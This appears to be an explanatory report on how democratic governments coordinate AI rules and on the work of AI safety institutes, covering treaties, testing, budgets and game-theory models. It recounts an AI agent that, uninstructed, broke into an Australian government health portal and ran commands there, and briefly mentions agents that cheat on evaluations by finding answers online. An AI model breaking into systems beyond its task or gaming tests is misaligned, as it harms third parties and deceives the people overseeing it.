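# International coordination on AI rules among democratic states and the role of AI safety institutes

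## What are shared AI rules and AI safety institutes?

Shared AI rules are laws, treaties, technical standards and promises that several governments adopt together, or at least write with each other in mind, to govern how companies build and release artificial intelligence. AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Both have taken their present shape since late 2023, mostly through the work of democracies including Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part in its own right.

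The rules and the institutes depend on each other. A government cannot sensibly restrict dangerous models unless it knows which ones are dangerous, and in 2023 most of the people able to judge this worked for the companies that made the models. An institute's test results, in turn, change little unless a law or promise attaches consequences to them.

### Kinds of rule

The strongest kind of rule is a binding law, because a regulator or court can punish companies that break it. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that only the largest models had passed when legislators chose it.

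A treaty is also binding, but it binds states. After a government signs a treaty, the national parliament usually has to approve it, and the state must then bring its law and practice into line. The AI example is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024.

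Specialist bodies write technical standards, and most are far more detailed than laws. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023, sets out how a company should manage its AI systems, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and what records it keeps. Following such a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

The last category is voluntary commitments, which no court or regulator can enforce. In 2023 the G7, a group of large, rich democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The code calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the code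 doesn't give a technical definition of either word. Two companies could therefore promise to honour the code and mean quite different things by it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of 38 mostly rich states, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and calls them the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The word "standard" causes some confusion here, because the Principles are a recommendation and for practical purposes belong with the promises. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, describes OECD recommendations as political commitments that members should try to carry out.

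### Harmonisation, interoperability and mutual recognition

Suppose a developer wants to offer one model in three countries, and each requires proof that the model will not help a user make a biological weapon. If the three governments have no arrangement, the developer must run three different tests and write three reports. CSIS gives a more extreme example in which a company must show its product is safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions, which would be wasteful and often too expensive to attempt.

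Governments can resolve this in three ways. One is harmonisation, in which they all adopt the same rule, including the same test and pass mark. The AI Act does this in the European Union by applying one text in all 27 countries.

Interoperability is a less demanding approach in which each government keeps its own rule but builds it on common definitions and methods, so that work done for one regulator also counts towards satisfying the next. CSIS compares this to a shared measuring stick. Regulators everywhere would measure "robustness" on the same scale, and each would then choose how much of it to require, as they already do for cars and aircraft, so both cautious and permissive countries could accept the arrangement.

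In the third way, mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept each other's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. The European Union and the United States do this for medicines, relying on each other's inspections of drug factories. Mutual recognition probably requires the most trust of the three, since a government that accepts foreign tests does not check for itself.

Most international work on AI so far has aimed at interoperability. The founding documents of the institutes' network use that word, and they do not commit any member to adopting another's rules or accepting another's results.

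### Frontier models, evaluations and institutes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The term entered diplomacy through the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, which described models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Under that definition the bar rises as models improve, and a model that met it in 2023 falls far short now. The AI Act instead sets a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, which more models pass as computing gets cheaper. A moving definition leaves developers unsure whether their models count, while a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover models that nobody would call advanced. CSIS noted in 2024 that governments had not agreed on what "frontier" meant, and listed this among the questions an international network might settle.

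An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. To measure a capability, testers might give the model a hundred pieces of software with known security flaws and count how many it can break into. To test a safeguard, they try to talk the model into giving help that it should refuse, and record how long that takes. When an outside body runs evaluations before the developer releases the model, this is called pre-deployment testing.

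The institutes mainly carry out evaluations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) surveys the bodies that existed in 2024 and identifies three features that the earliest ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had in common. They were technical bodies inside government, they had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and left other questions about AI to other agencies, and they had no regulatory powers, so they could not order a company to do anything.

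The European Union's AI Office differs from the other institutes in being a regulator, since it enforces the AI Act. Like them, it also runs a safety unit, evaluates models and sends people to meetings of the institutes. Because of this mix of roles, Araujo and colleagues treated it as related to the first institutes but left it out of their "first wave". Discussions of international cooperation normally include it in the group, and "institute" here covers it too.

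"Safety" has a narrow meaning in this context. The Bletchley Declaration associated it with deliberate misuse of the most capable models and loss of human control over them, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. Many people use "AI safety" more broadly, to include biased hiring software or weak systems that fail in ordinary ways. CSIS noted that the two usages confuse readers, and followed the American institute in using the narrow one.

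### From Bletchley to San Francisco

Britain created the first AI safety institute. In April 2023 its government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to bring in expertise on the most advanced models, and in September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where every government that attended, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Around the same time, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute.

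The British and American institutes had the same purpose but differed greatly in scale. Araujo and colleagues put the British institute's funding at £100 million up to 2030, with dozens of researchers. They put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024–25, with around a dozen staff. Japan set up an institute in February 2024, the European Union launched the AI Office around the same time, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre.

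Cooperation was bilateral at first. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum to work closely together, and the American institute opened a technical dialogue with the AI Office. Britain also made arrangements with Canada and France.

Cooperation expanded from pairs to a group at the second summit, in Seoul, where ten countries and the European Union issued the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science on 21 May 2024. CSIS treats the statement as the founding document of the network. The signatories aimed to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". In the wording that CSIS quotes, their cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information, developing best practice, and exchanging evaluations or building them jointly. The statement set no targets and created no formal mechanisms for this work.

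The group's membership changed before it first met. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul and seemed likely to be founding members. In September 2024 the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced the members for the first meeting, which included Kenya but not Germany or Italy. Those two countries are still represented indirectly through the AI Office.

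The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its ten members were the European Commission, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. When CSIS surveyed the members shortly before the meeting, France, Kenya and Australia had not yet officially named an institute. The founding text allows for this by including "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

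That text, the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), runs to about a page and names four areas of work:

- **Research:** members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with the wider scientific community, and to share the most relevant results.
- **Testing:** they plan to build common best practices for testing advanced systems, which may include joint exercises and sharing the results of tests done at home.
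- **Guidance:** they plan to develop shared approaches to such matters as interpreting test results.
- **Inclusion:** they plan to share information and tools with countries in every region and at every level of development.

All four are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the verbs are "plan", "intend" and "hope". The mission statement is itself a voluntary commitment, and it is so loose that a member could share none of its test results and still argue that it had complied. Some of that caution was hard to avoid, since bodies without regulatory powers cannot limit their governments' freedom to decide.

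The network has changed its name but kept the same ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists them under the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

### Which states count as democratic?

None of the main groupings applies a strict test of democracy, though people often describe this work as cooperation among democracies. The mission statement does not contain the word "democracies". It refers to benefits for "all of humanity" and sets no condition on how members govern themselves. The G7 chooses its own members. The OECD expects candidates for membership to be committed to democracy, but keeps members whose democracies have since weakened. The Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, a set of promises on testing and reporting that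 governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, is open to further endorsements.

Two widely used measures give a rough check on the label. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies (which hold multiparty elections that are not free or fair enough) and closed autocracies (which hold no multiparty elections for the executive). *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives V-Dem's classification for 2025. Freedom House, an American non-profit, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100 in *Countries and Territories* and labels each country Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

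| Group | States | Autocracies, according to Nord and colleagues | Rated below "Free" by Freedom House |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 (plus the EU) | None | None |
| OECD | 38 | Hungary, Mexico (borderline), Türkiye | Hungary (65), Mexico (58), Türkiye (32) |
| The Network | 9 (plus the EU) | Singapore | Kenya (49), Singapore (48) |
| Paris Declaration | 9 | Bahrain, Sierra Leone (borderline) | Bahrain (12), Sierra Leone (61) |

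So the label fits every G7 member and most members of the other groups, though it fits the G7 less well than it did. Nord and colleagues downgraded the United States from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025, the first time in over 50 years that it has fallen below the top category. Its Freedom House score of 81 is also the lowest in the G7.

Borderline cases deserve some caution because the two measures do not always agree. Freedom House scores Kenya and Singapore one point apart, but Nord and colleagues, using V-Dem's method, place Kenya just inside the democracies and Singapore well outside. Sierra Leone scores 12 points higher than Kenya at Freedom House, yet V-Dem classifies Sierra Leone as an autocracy and Kenya as a democracy. The measures agree on Bahrain, which V-Dem classifies as a closed autocracy and Freedom House as Not Free.

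The label "democratic" fits least well in the wider circle around the OECD. States outside the organisation can adhere to its AI Principles, and according to the OECD, Egypt became the first Arab and African country to do so in 2021. Saudi Arabia followed in June 2025 (Saudi Gazette, *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation*, 2025). In February 2026 it also joined the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a body of 46 countries and the European Union that works within the OECD. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, applicants must adhere to the Principles, take an active role in responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and be able to nominate experts. The existing members then decide by consensus. Freedom House scores Saudi Arabia 9 out of 100 for freedom, the same as China.

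The list of Paris signatories grew within a day or so. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) first listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By 10 November, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to all four groups in the table. The United States belongs to the other three but did not sign in Paris, although the American companies Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

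## Why would governments coordinate their AI rules?

Governments have four main reasons to coordinate their AI rules. AI built in one country can harm people in another, companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, developers spend money meeting many versions of the same requirement, and few states can afford to test advanced models alone. These reasons vary in strength and call for different kinds of agreement.

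### Harm that crosses borders

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by browsing the web and running code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

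Nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. According to the transcript of the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), OpenAI's research team had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reported that the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of the program files and settings, and wrote a small test file.

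Investigators found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The slow flow of information was more worrying.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
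| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach in its own records, and about 29 more to report it. A legal duty to report promptly on discovery would have shortened the reporting delay, but not the time it took to find the breach. Australia was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email, which no treaty would have prevented.

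Australia is now trying to fix much of this with national law. In November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The regulator could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents.

One reason for governments to coordinate their AI rules is that the country hosting a developer bears most of the cost of regulating it, while some of the harm the developer causes falls on other countries. The United States gets the jobs and tax revenue from OpenAI, but the intrusion happened in Australia. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and it usually leaves the host country with too little incentive to be careful. Another reason is that a government has less leverage over developers that don't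 operate in its country. Australia can threaten OpenAI with penalties because the company does business there, but it would have much less leverage over a developer with no Australian staff or customers. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), recommended encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage" with them.

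The same review found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, and called for international cooperation to strengthen standards and oversight. Albanese had argued more broadly for cooperation at the United Nations on the day he disclosed the breach, telling the General Assembly that "we can only do it together", according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). OpenAI apologised a few days later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it called the breach a new kind of incident and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such cases.

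Pre-deployment testing, the institutes' best-known activity, might have missed the agent involved in the breach entirely, because it was an internal model that OpenAI was using in its own training and evaluation. A shared duty to watch internal agents and warn the affected government would have been far more useful. This wouldn't require identical AI laws, but countries would need to agree on what counts as an incident, how soon a company must report it, and which office should receive the report.

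### Regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to the country with the least demanding rules. If companies can easily do this, a government that raises its standards loses investment and gains little safety, since the risky work continues abroad. Other governments notice and keep their own standards low.

How easily a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on what the rule covers. The AI Act applies to developers that offer their models in the European Union, wherever they are based, so moving an office from Paris to Dubai would not exempt a company that still wants European customers. Rules on training and internal use are easier to avoid, because a company can do both in a country where it sells nothing. The arbitrage argument for coordination is therefore strongest for internal research such as OpenAI's, and weaker for products on sale.

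In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) describe governments as strategic players that use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote national interests, while companies try to influence the rules or exploit the differences between them. Both sides face a trade-off because separate rules allow arbitrage but also fragment the market, which makes it more expensive to operate in many countries. Lancieri and colleagues expect this to create pressure for harmonisation among "clubs of countries that share similar interests", but they also expect the high stakes to pull governments back towards isolation.

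Evidence from the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing makes regulatory arbitrage in AI plausible, but it doesn't measure how much takes place. Coordination could also make company influence worse, because lobbyists would need to weaken only one international rule instead of thirty separate ones.

### Duplicated compliance and scarce testers

Companies complain most often about duplication. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) describes firms that do not know which principles and standards to follow, whether a particular state's or province's rules apply to them, or which auditors to hire. It cites datasets of more than 1,400 international standards related to AI and more than 200 federal and state laws and regulations in the United States. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Google would benefit from simpler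 rules, but these numbers make the confusion plausible.

Replacing ten separate $1 million tests with one shared test would save a company up to $9 million. That is a lot for a company with fifty employees but very little for one that spends billions on computing, and the duties on frontier models fall mainly on the larger companies. Avoiding duplicate costs is therefore a good reason to coordinate rules for ordinary AI products, but a fairly weak reason to coordinate rules for frontier safety, except where the tests take up the time of scarce experts.

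Hadfield and Clark argued in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and regulators suffer from a "technical deficit", meaning that they struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Hiring is expensive, and even rich countries differ widely in what they will pay, as the early budgets in Britain and the United States showed. But once one institute has worked out how to measure whether a model helps with cyberattacks, nine others can copy the method at almost no cost.

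Because tests cost little to copy, governments are also tempted to wait for someone else to develop them. If every member of a group waits, no tests get built. Governments should still keep some duplication, because a second team that repeats a test may catch the first team's errors. A sensible arrangement would probably divide up the expensive work of developing tests and have more than one team run the important ones.

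Hadfield and Clark proposed a different remedy, in which governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from them. (Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of those companies.) A government would then need to employ fewer experts, but still enough to tell a good private regulator from a lenient one.

### Two different problems

Agreements about AI rules can fail in two different ways, and simple game theory makes the difference clear. In each table below, Country A chooses a row and Country B chooses a column. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are invented and show only how much each country likes an outcome.

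Suppose that A and B want a common format for test reports. A already uses format X and B already uses format Y.

| | B uses X | B uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses X** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If countries A and B use different formats, nobody can compare results and both countries get nothing. They may argue for years about which format to choose, but once they agree, both will keep the agreement without any inspector or penalty. Suppose they choose X, though B would have preferred Y. If B switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 0. A would also lose by switching alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

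Next, suppose that each country decides whether to impose a costly safety duty on its developers.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model, two countries, A and B, each choose strict or lax AI rules, and points measure how well each one does. If both are strict, each gets 3 points. If both are lax, each gets 1, because accidents hurt both. If only one is lax, it gets 4, because it attracts investment and still benefits from its neighbour's caution, while the strict country gets 0. A therefore does better by being lax whether B is strict (4 against 3) or lax (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a signed promise to be strict does not solve it, because each country still gains by breaking the promise.

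Real agreements can involve both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma. Agreeing on a definition of "frontier model" or a way to score a cyber test is close to a coordination game, while a duty to hold back a profitable model until it passes that test is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. This probably helps explain why the Network's founding texts concentrate on methods and interoperability and let each government decide how strict to be.

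### Why the speed of detection matters

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both countries start out strict, and each plans to stay strict until it sees the other cheat, and then to be lax for good. Game theorists call this plan a "grim trigger".

Let δ (delta) stand for the weight that a country gives to the next round compared with the present one. If δ is 0.5, a point in the next round is worth half a point today, a point in the round after that is worth a quarter, and so on. A country that always keeps the agreement earns

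3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it cheats, and the other country sees this after one round, it earns 4 once and 1 in every later round:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3.

Suppose the other country needs two rounds to notice the cheating. The cheat earns 4 twice before its payoff drops to 1, for a total of 4 + 4δ + δ²/(1 − δ). The same steps give 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ², so δ² must be at least 1/3 and δ at least about 0.58. The minimum δ rises to about 0.69 with a delay of three rounds and about 0.76 with four.

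For a country with δ = 0.5, keeping the agreement is worth 6 points. Cheating is worth 5 if the other side notices after one round, and 6.5 if noticing takes two. The speed of detection alone therefore determines whether the government keeps the agreement or breaks it.

Faster measurement therefore makes agreements easier to sustain, which gives the institutes a role even though they can't punish anyone. Prompt incident reports, and tests that show within weeks whether a country's developers meet the agreed standard, shorten the time in which a country can benefit from cheating. OpenAI's breach was a company's failure, not a state's broken promise, but a partner government that had to judge American oversight from such incidents would have been relying on information nearly three months old.

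The model's first serious limit is that it makes cooperation look too easy. A government that discounts the future by an ordinary 5% a year has a δ of 0.95, and with these payoffs it would keep its word even if cheating took 21 years to discover. Governments worry about cheating because other things lower δ or raise the temptation. A minister may expect to lose office at the next election. A state may believe that a year's lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, in which case there may be no later round when others could punish it. If the payoff from being the only cheater rises from 4 to 5, the required δ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when cheating takes one round to discover, and from 0.58 to 0.71 when it takes two.

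The grim trigger is also too harsh for real use. It punishes a false alarm as severely as deliberate cheating, so one faulty test could end cooperation permanently. Fast but error-prone measurement could therefore do more damage than slow, accurate measurement. Carrying out the punishment also hurts the punisher, whose payoff falls from 3 to 1, and both governments would be tempted to forgive and start again. Permanent laxness is another stable outcome of the game, so two countries that begin by distrusting each other may never escape it. In practice, there are also more than two countries, with unequal power and dozens of separate rules to monitor.

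The players in the model also know exactly how much they would lose from a failure, which real governments do not. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to climate experiments in which people had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster. When they were unsure where the threshold for disaster lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed, because each person doubted that the others would contribute and so held back.

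Mengesha argued that AI has the same weakness. Developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and barely cover how different organisations would respond together after one. Preparing a joint response is a public good, since everybody benefits but the burden falls on those who slow down or keep staff on standby. Mengesha proposed that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that" in a registry run by a public authority, so that each would know what to expect from the others before a crisis.

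The proposal concerns organisations rather than treaties between states, but governments could use the idea too. Mengesha cited the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain disease outbreaks within set times. Under an AI equivalent, OpenAI would have had a better point of contact than a public mailbox.

### The case against coordination

Coordination makes it more likely that every government adopts the same bad rule. If ten countries each have a 20% chance of choosing badly and they choose independently, about two will go wrong on average, and the chance that all ten do is roughly one in ten million. If they adopt a common rule with the same 20% chance of being bad, the average is still two, but the chance that all ten go wrong rises to 20%. The mistake would also be harder to correct, because changing the rule would need everyone's consent and no country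 would have tried an alternative.

Well-meant AI rules can go wrong. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose model, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. A weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all. In one worked example, this happened in two of three areas of use, while regulating only the builder improved safety slightly in all three. The intuition is that the builder can do less about safety when it knows the specialists must make up the difference. The result is theoretical and involves a single regulator, but many legislators would find such a rule reasonable, and a group of countries could easily agree on it.

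Separate national rules also let governments learn from each other. Australia is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. If the law works, other countries can copy it. If it drives developers away or proves impossible to enforce, only Australia bears the consequences. The American judge Louis Brandeis made this argument for federalism in 1932, when he described individual states as laboratories that could try new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

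Letting countries try different rules and compare the results works less well for frontier AI than for most policies. A failed experiment with lax rules may harm people in countries that never agreed to take part. There are also only a few frontier developers, and if they follow the strictest country's rules everywhere, it becomes hard to tell which country's law had which effect. Countries learn most from these experiments when they all measure the results in the same way, so even governments that favor different national rules have a reason to coordinate on measurement.

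Finally, a large market may be able to spread its rules without any agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. When the European Union sets a strict standard, a company that wants European customers must meet it, and often finds it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere than to make a separate European version. Microsoft, for instance, extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 data protection law to its customers worldwide. Bradford argued that the effect depends on five conditions: a large market, a capable regulator, a preference for strict rules, a target of regulation that cannot easily move away (such as consumers rather than capital), and a product that is costly to split into different versions.

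AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer will not usually train a frontier model twice, so a European rule about training or safety testing may well affect the model that Australians and Canadians use. A rule about labels or features is much easier to confine to Europe, because the company can switch labels and features on or off by country.

Where the Brussels effect works, smaller countries get some protection without passing their own rules, but they have no say in the European Union's rules and no right to the information companies report under them. The AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the European Union's AI Office, but it does not require anyone to share those reports with Australia. To get that information, Australia would need either an agreement with the European Union or its own reporting law.

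## What can AI safety institutes do, and what can they not do?

AI safety institutes can test a model, tell its developer and their own government what they found, and publish methods for others to use. Most cannot make a developer hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. The exception is the European Union's AI Office, which has some power to require all three because it enforces a law.

The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) around the end of September 2026. "CAISI" here refers to the office under all three names.

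### Research, standards and cooperation

Araujo and colleagues found that the first institutes had three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluations were central to each of them.

The institutes' research is mostly about how to measure things that nobody has measured well before. The British institute released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, so other teams don't have to build their own. It has also studied safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. Nuclear plant operators have long had to write similar documents.

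Institutes turn research into guidance through their work on standards. In 2024 the American institute drafted voluntary advice on preventing misuse of powerful models. It covered which threats developers should consider, how to set risk thresholds and how to protect models from theft. The AI Office's work on standards has more force because it contributes to the regulation of companies.

AI safety institutes can cooperate with other agencies in their own government as well as with other countries. The American institute, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. It leads a taskforce on national security testing that brings together experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Internationally, institutes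 sign bilateral agreements and run joint exercises.

Few institutes do all of this. Araujo and colleagues expected Britain and the United States to develop most of the tests and other members to adopt them. Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. This division of work saves money, but it makes the whole group depend on two institutes, one of which has had a difficult 2026.

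### How a pre-deployment test works

A test starts with an access agreement. CAISI signed its first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover testing before and after release. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

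Developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. This matters because the ordinary version of a model will refuse to help make a weapon. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked that time, but testers also need to know what the model could do if somebody got around the safeguard or stole the model.

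The institute then chooses which risks to test. CAISI's official remit, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The British tests that Araujo and colleagues described in 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, models acting on their own, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A good result on these tests is not evidence that a model is safe in other ways.

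Next, testers try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model that gets one question and no tools will usually perform worse than it would for a determined attacker, so testers give it software tools, vary the instructions and let it try many times. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a test system on each independent attempt. A tester who stopped after one failure would badly underestimate the model, because the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

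The same arithmetic limits what a good result can prove. If the model fails all 100 attempts, its true success rate could still be around 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who also made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Scores can also be too high. An agent that finds the answers online may get full marks without having the skill being tested, and CAISI's researchers have written about this kind of cheating.

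The testers then report to the developer, normally in private. The developer decides what to fix and whether to release the model.

Finally, the institute may publish its findings, or the developer may mention them in the model's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Often neither happens. CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small office, but the total does not show how many tests came before release, what they found or whether developers acted on them.

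### The institutes compared

The British institute is much larger than the American one, although the United States has most of the leading developers. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, largely because it included CAISI's $10 million loan. It spread the loan over two years, which brings CAISI's budget to about $15 million this year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

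The table combines these figures with older ones, including those from the 2024 survey by Araujo and colleagues. It mixes one-off grants with annual budgets, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

| Institute | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80–90 million a year; over three times CAISI's staff | None | By agreement, often before release |
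| US CAISI | $10–15 million a year | None | By agreement with five named developers |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up; over 125 staff in 2025 | Enforces the AI Act | Can require it by law |
| Japan | Budget unclear in 2024 | None | By consent; planned to use partners' tests |
| South Korea | Part of a state-funded research institute | None | By consent |
| Singapore | $37 million in 2022 for the centre that became the institute | None | By consent |
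| Canada | C$50 million over five years | None | By consent |
| France | Draws on staff of existing public bodies | None | By consent |
| Australia | A$29.9 million at its announcement in 2025 | None; the government plans a separate regulator | By consent |
| Kenya | Had not named an institute when the Network launched | None | By consent |

American legislators have proposed giving CAISI more money. Transformer reported in mid-2026 that one draft bill would authorise $100 million. Another would raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed, and write its role into law. The legal status may matter more than the money, because it would make the office harder for a future administration to abolish.

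### The AI Office as a regulator

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer and run its own tests on the model. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, limit the model's availability in the European market, or withdraw it from that market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

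A developer can decline to answer questions from the British institute, but it risks a fine if it declines to answer the European Commission.

Araujo and colleagues gave reasons for setting up the early institutes without regulatory powers. An agency that can punish companies must follow procedures to treat them fairly and be open about its decisions. Without those duties, the institutes stayed small and quick. They also hired well-known researchers, such as Paul Christiano, who joined the American institute after helping develop a standard method for training models with human feedback. Having no regulatory powers was also supposed to keep the institutes out of politics, but it has not done so in the United States.

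### New names and narrower remits

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, on research into criminal uses of AI.

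The American change came in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that governments had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. The center's current remit does not mention bias or discrimination.

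The change probably affected testing less than the new names suggest. The British tests described in 2024 were already mostly about security, and the Bletchley Declaration had also given priority to those risks. The bigger loss is that neither institute is now an obvious place to study whether a model treats people unfairly.

CAISI's remit now also includes representing the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. These duties fit awkwardly with international cooperation, because other members of the Network are working on common methods with an office whose job includes resisting some of the rules those methods might support. Members can still agree on how to score a cyber test, but they have more reason to check who benefits from the scoring.

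### CAISI in 2026

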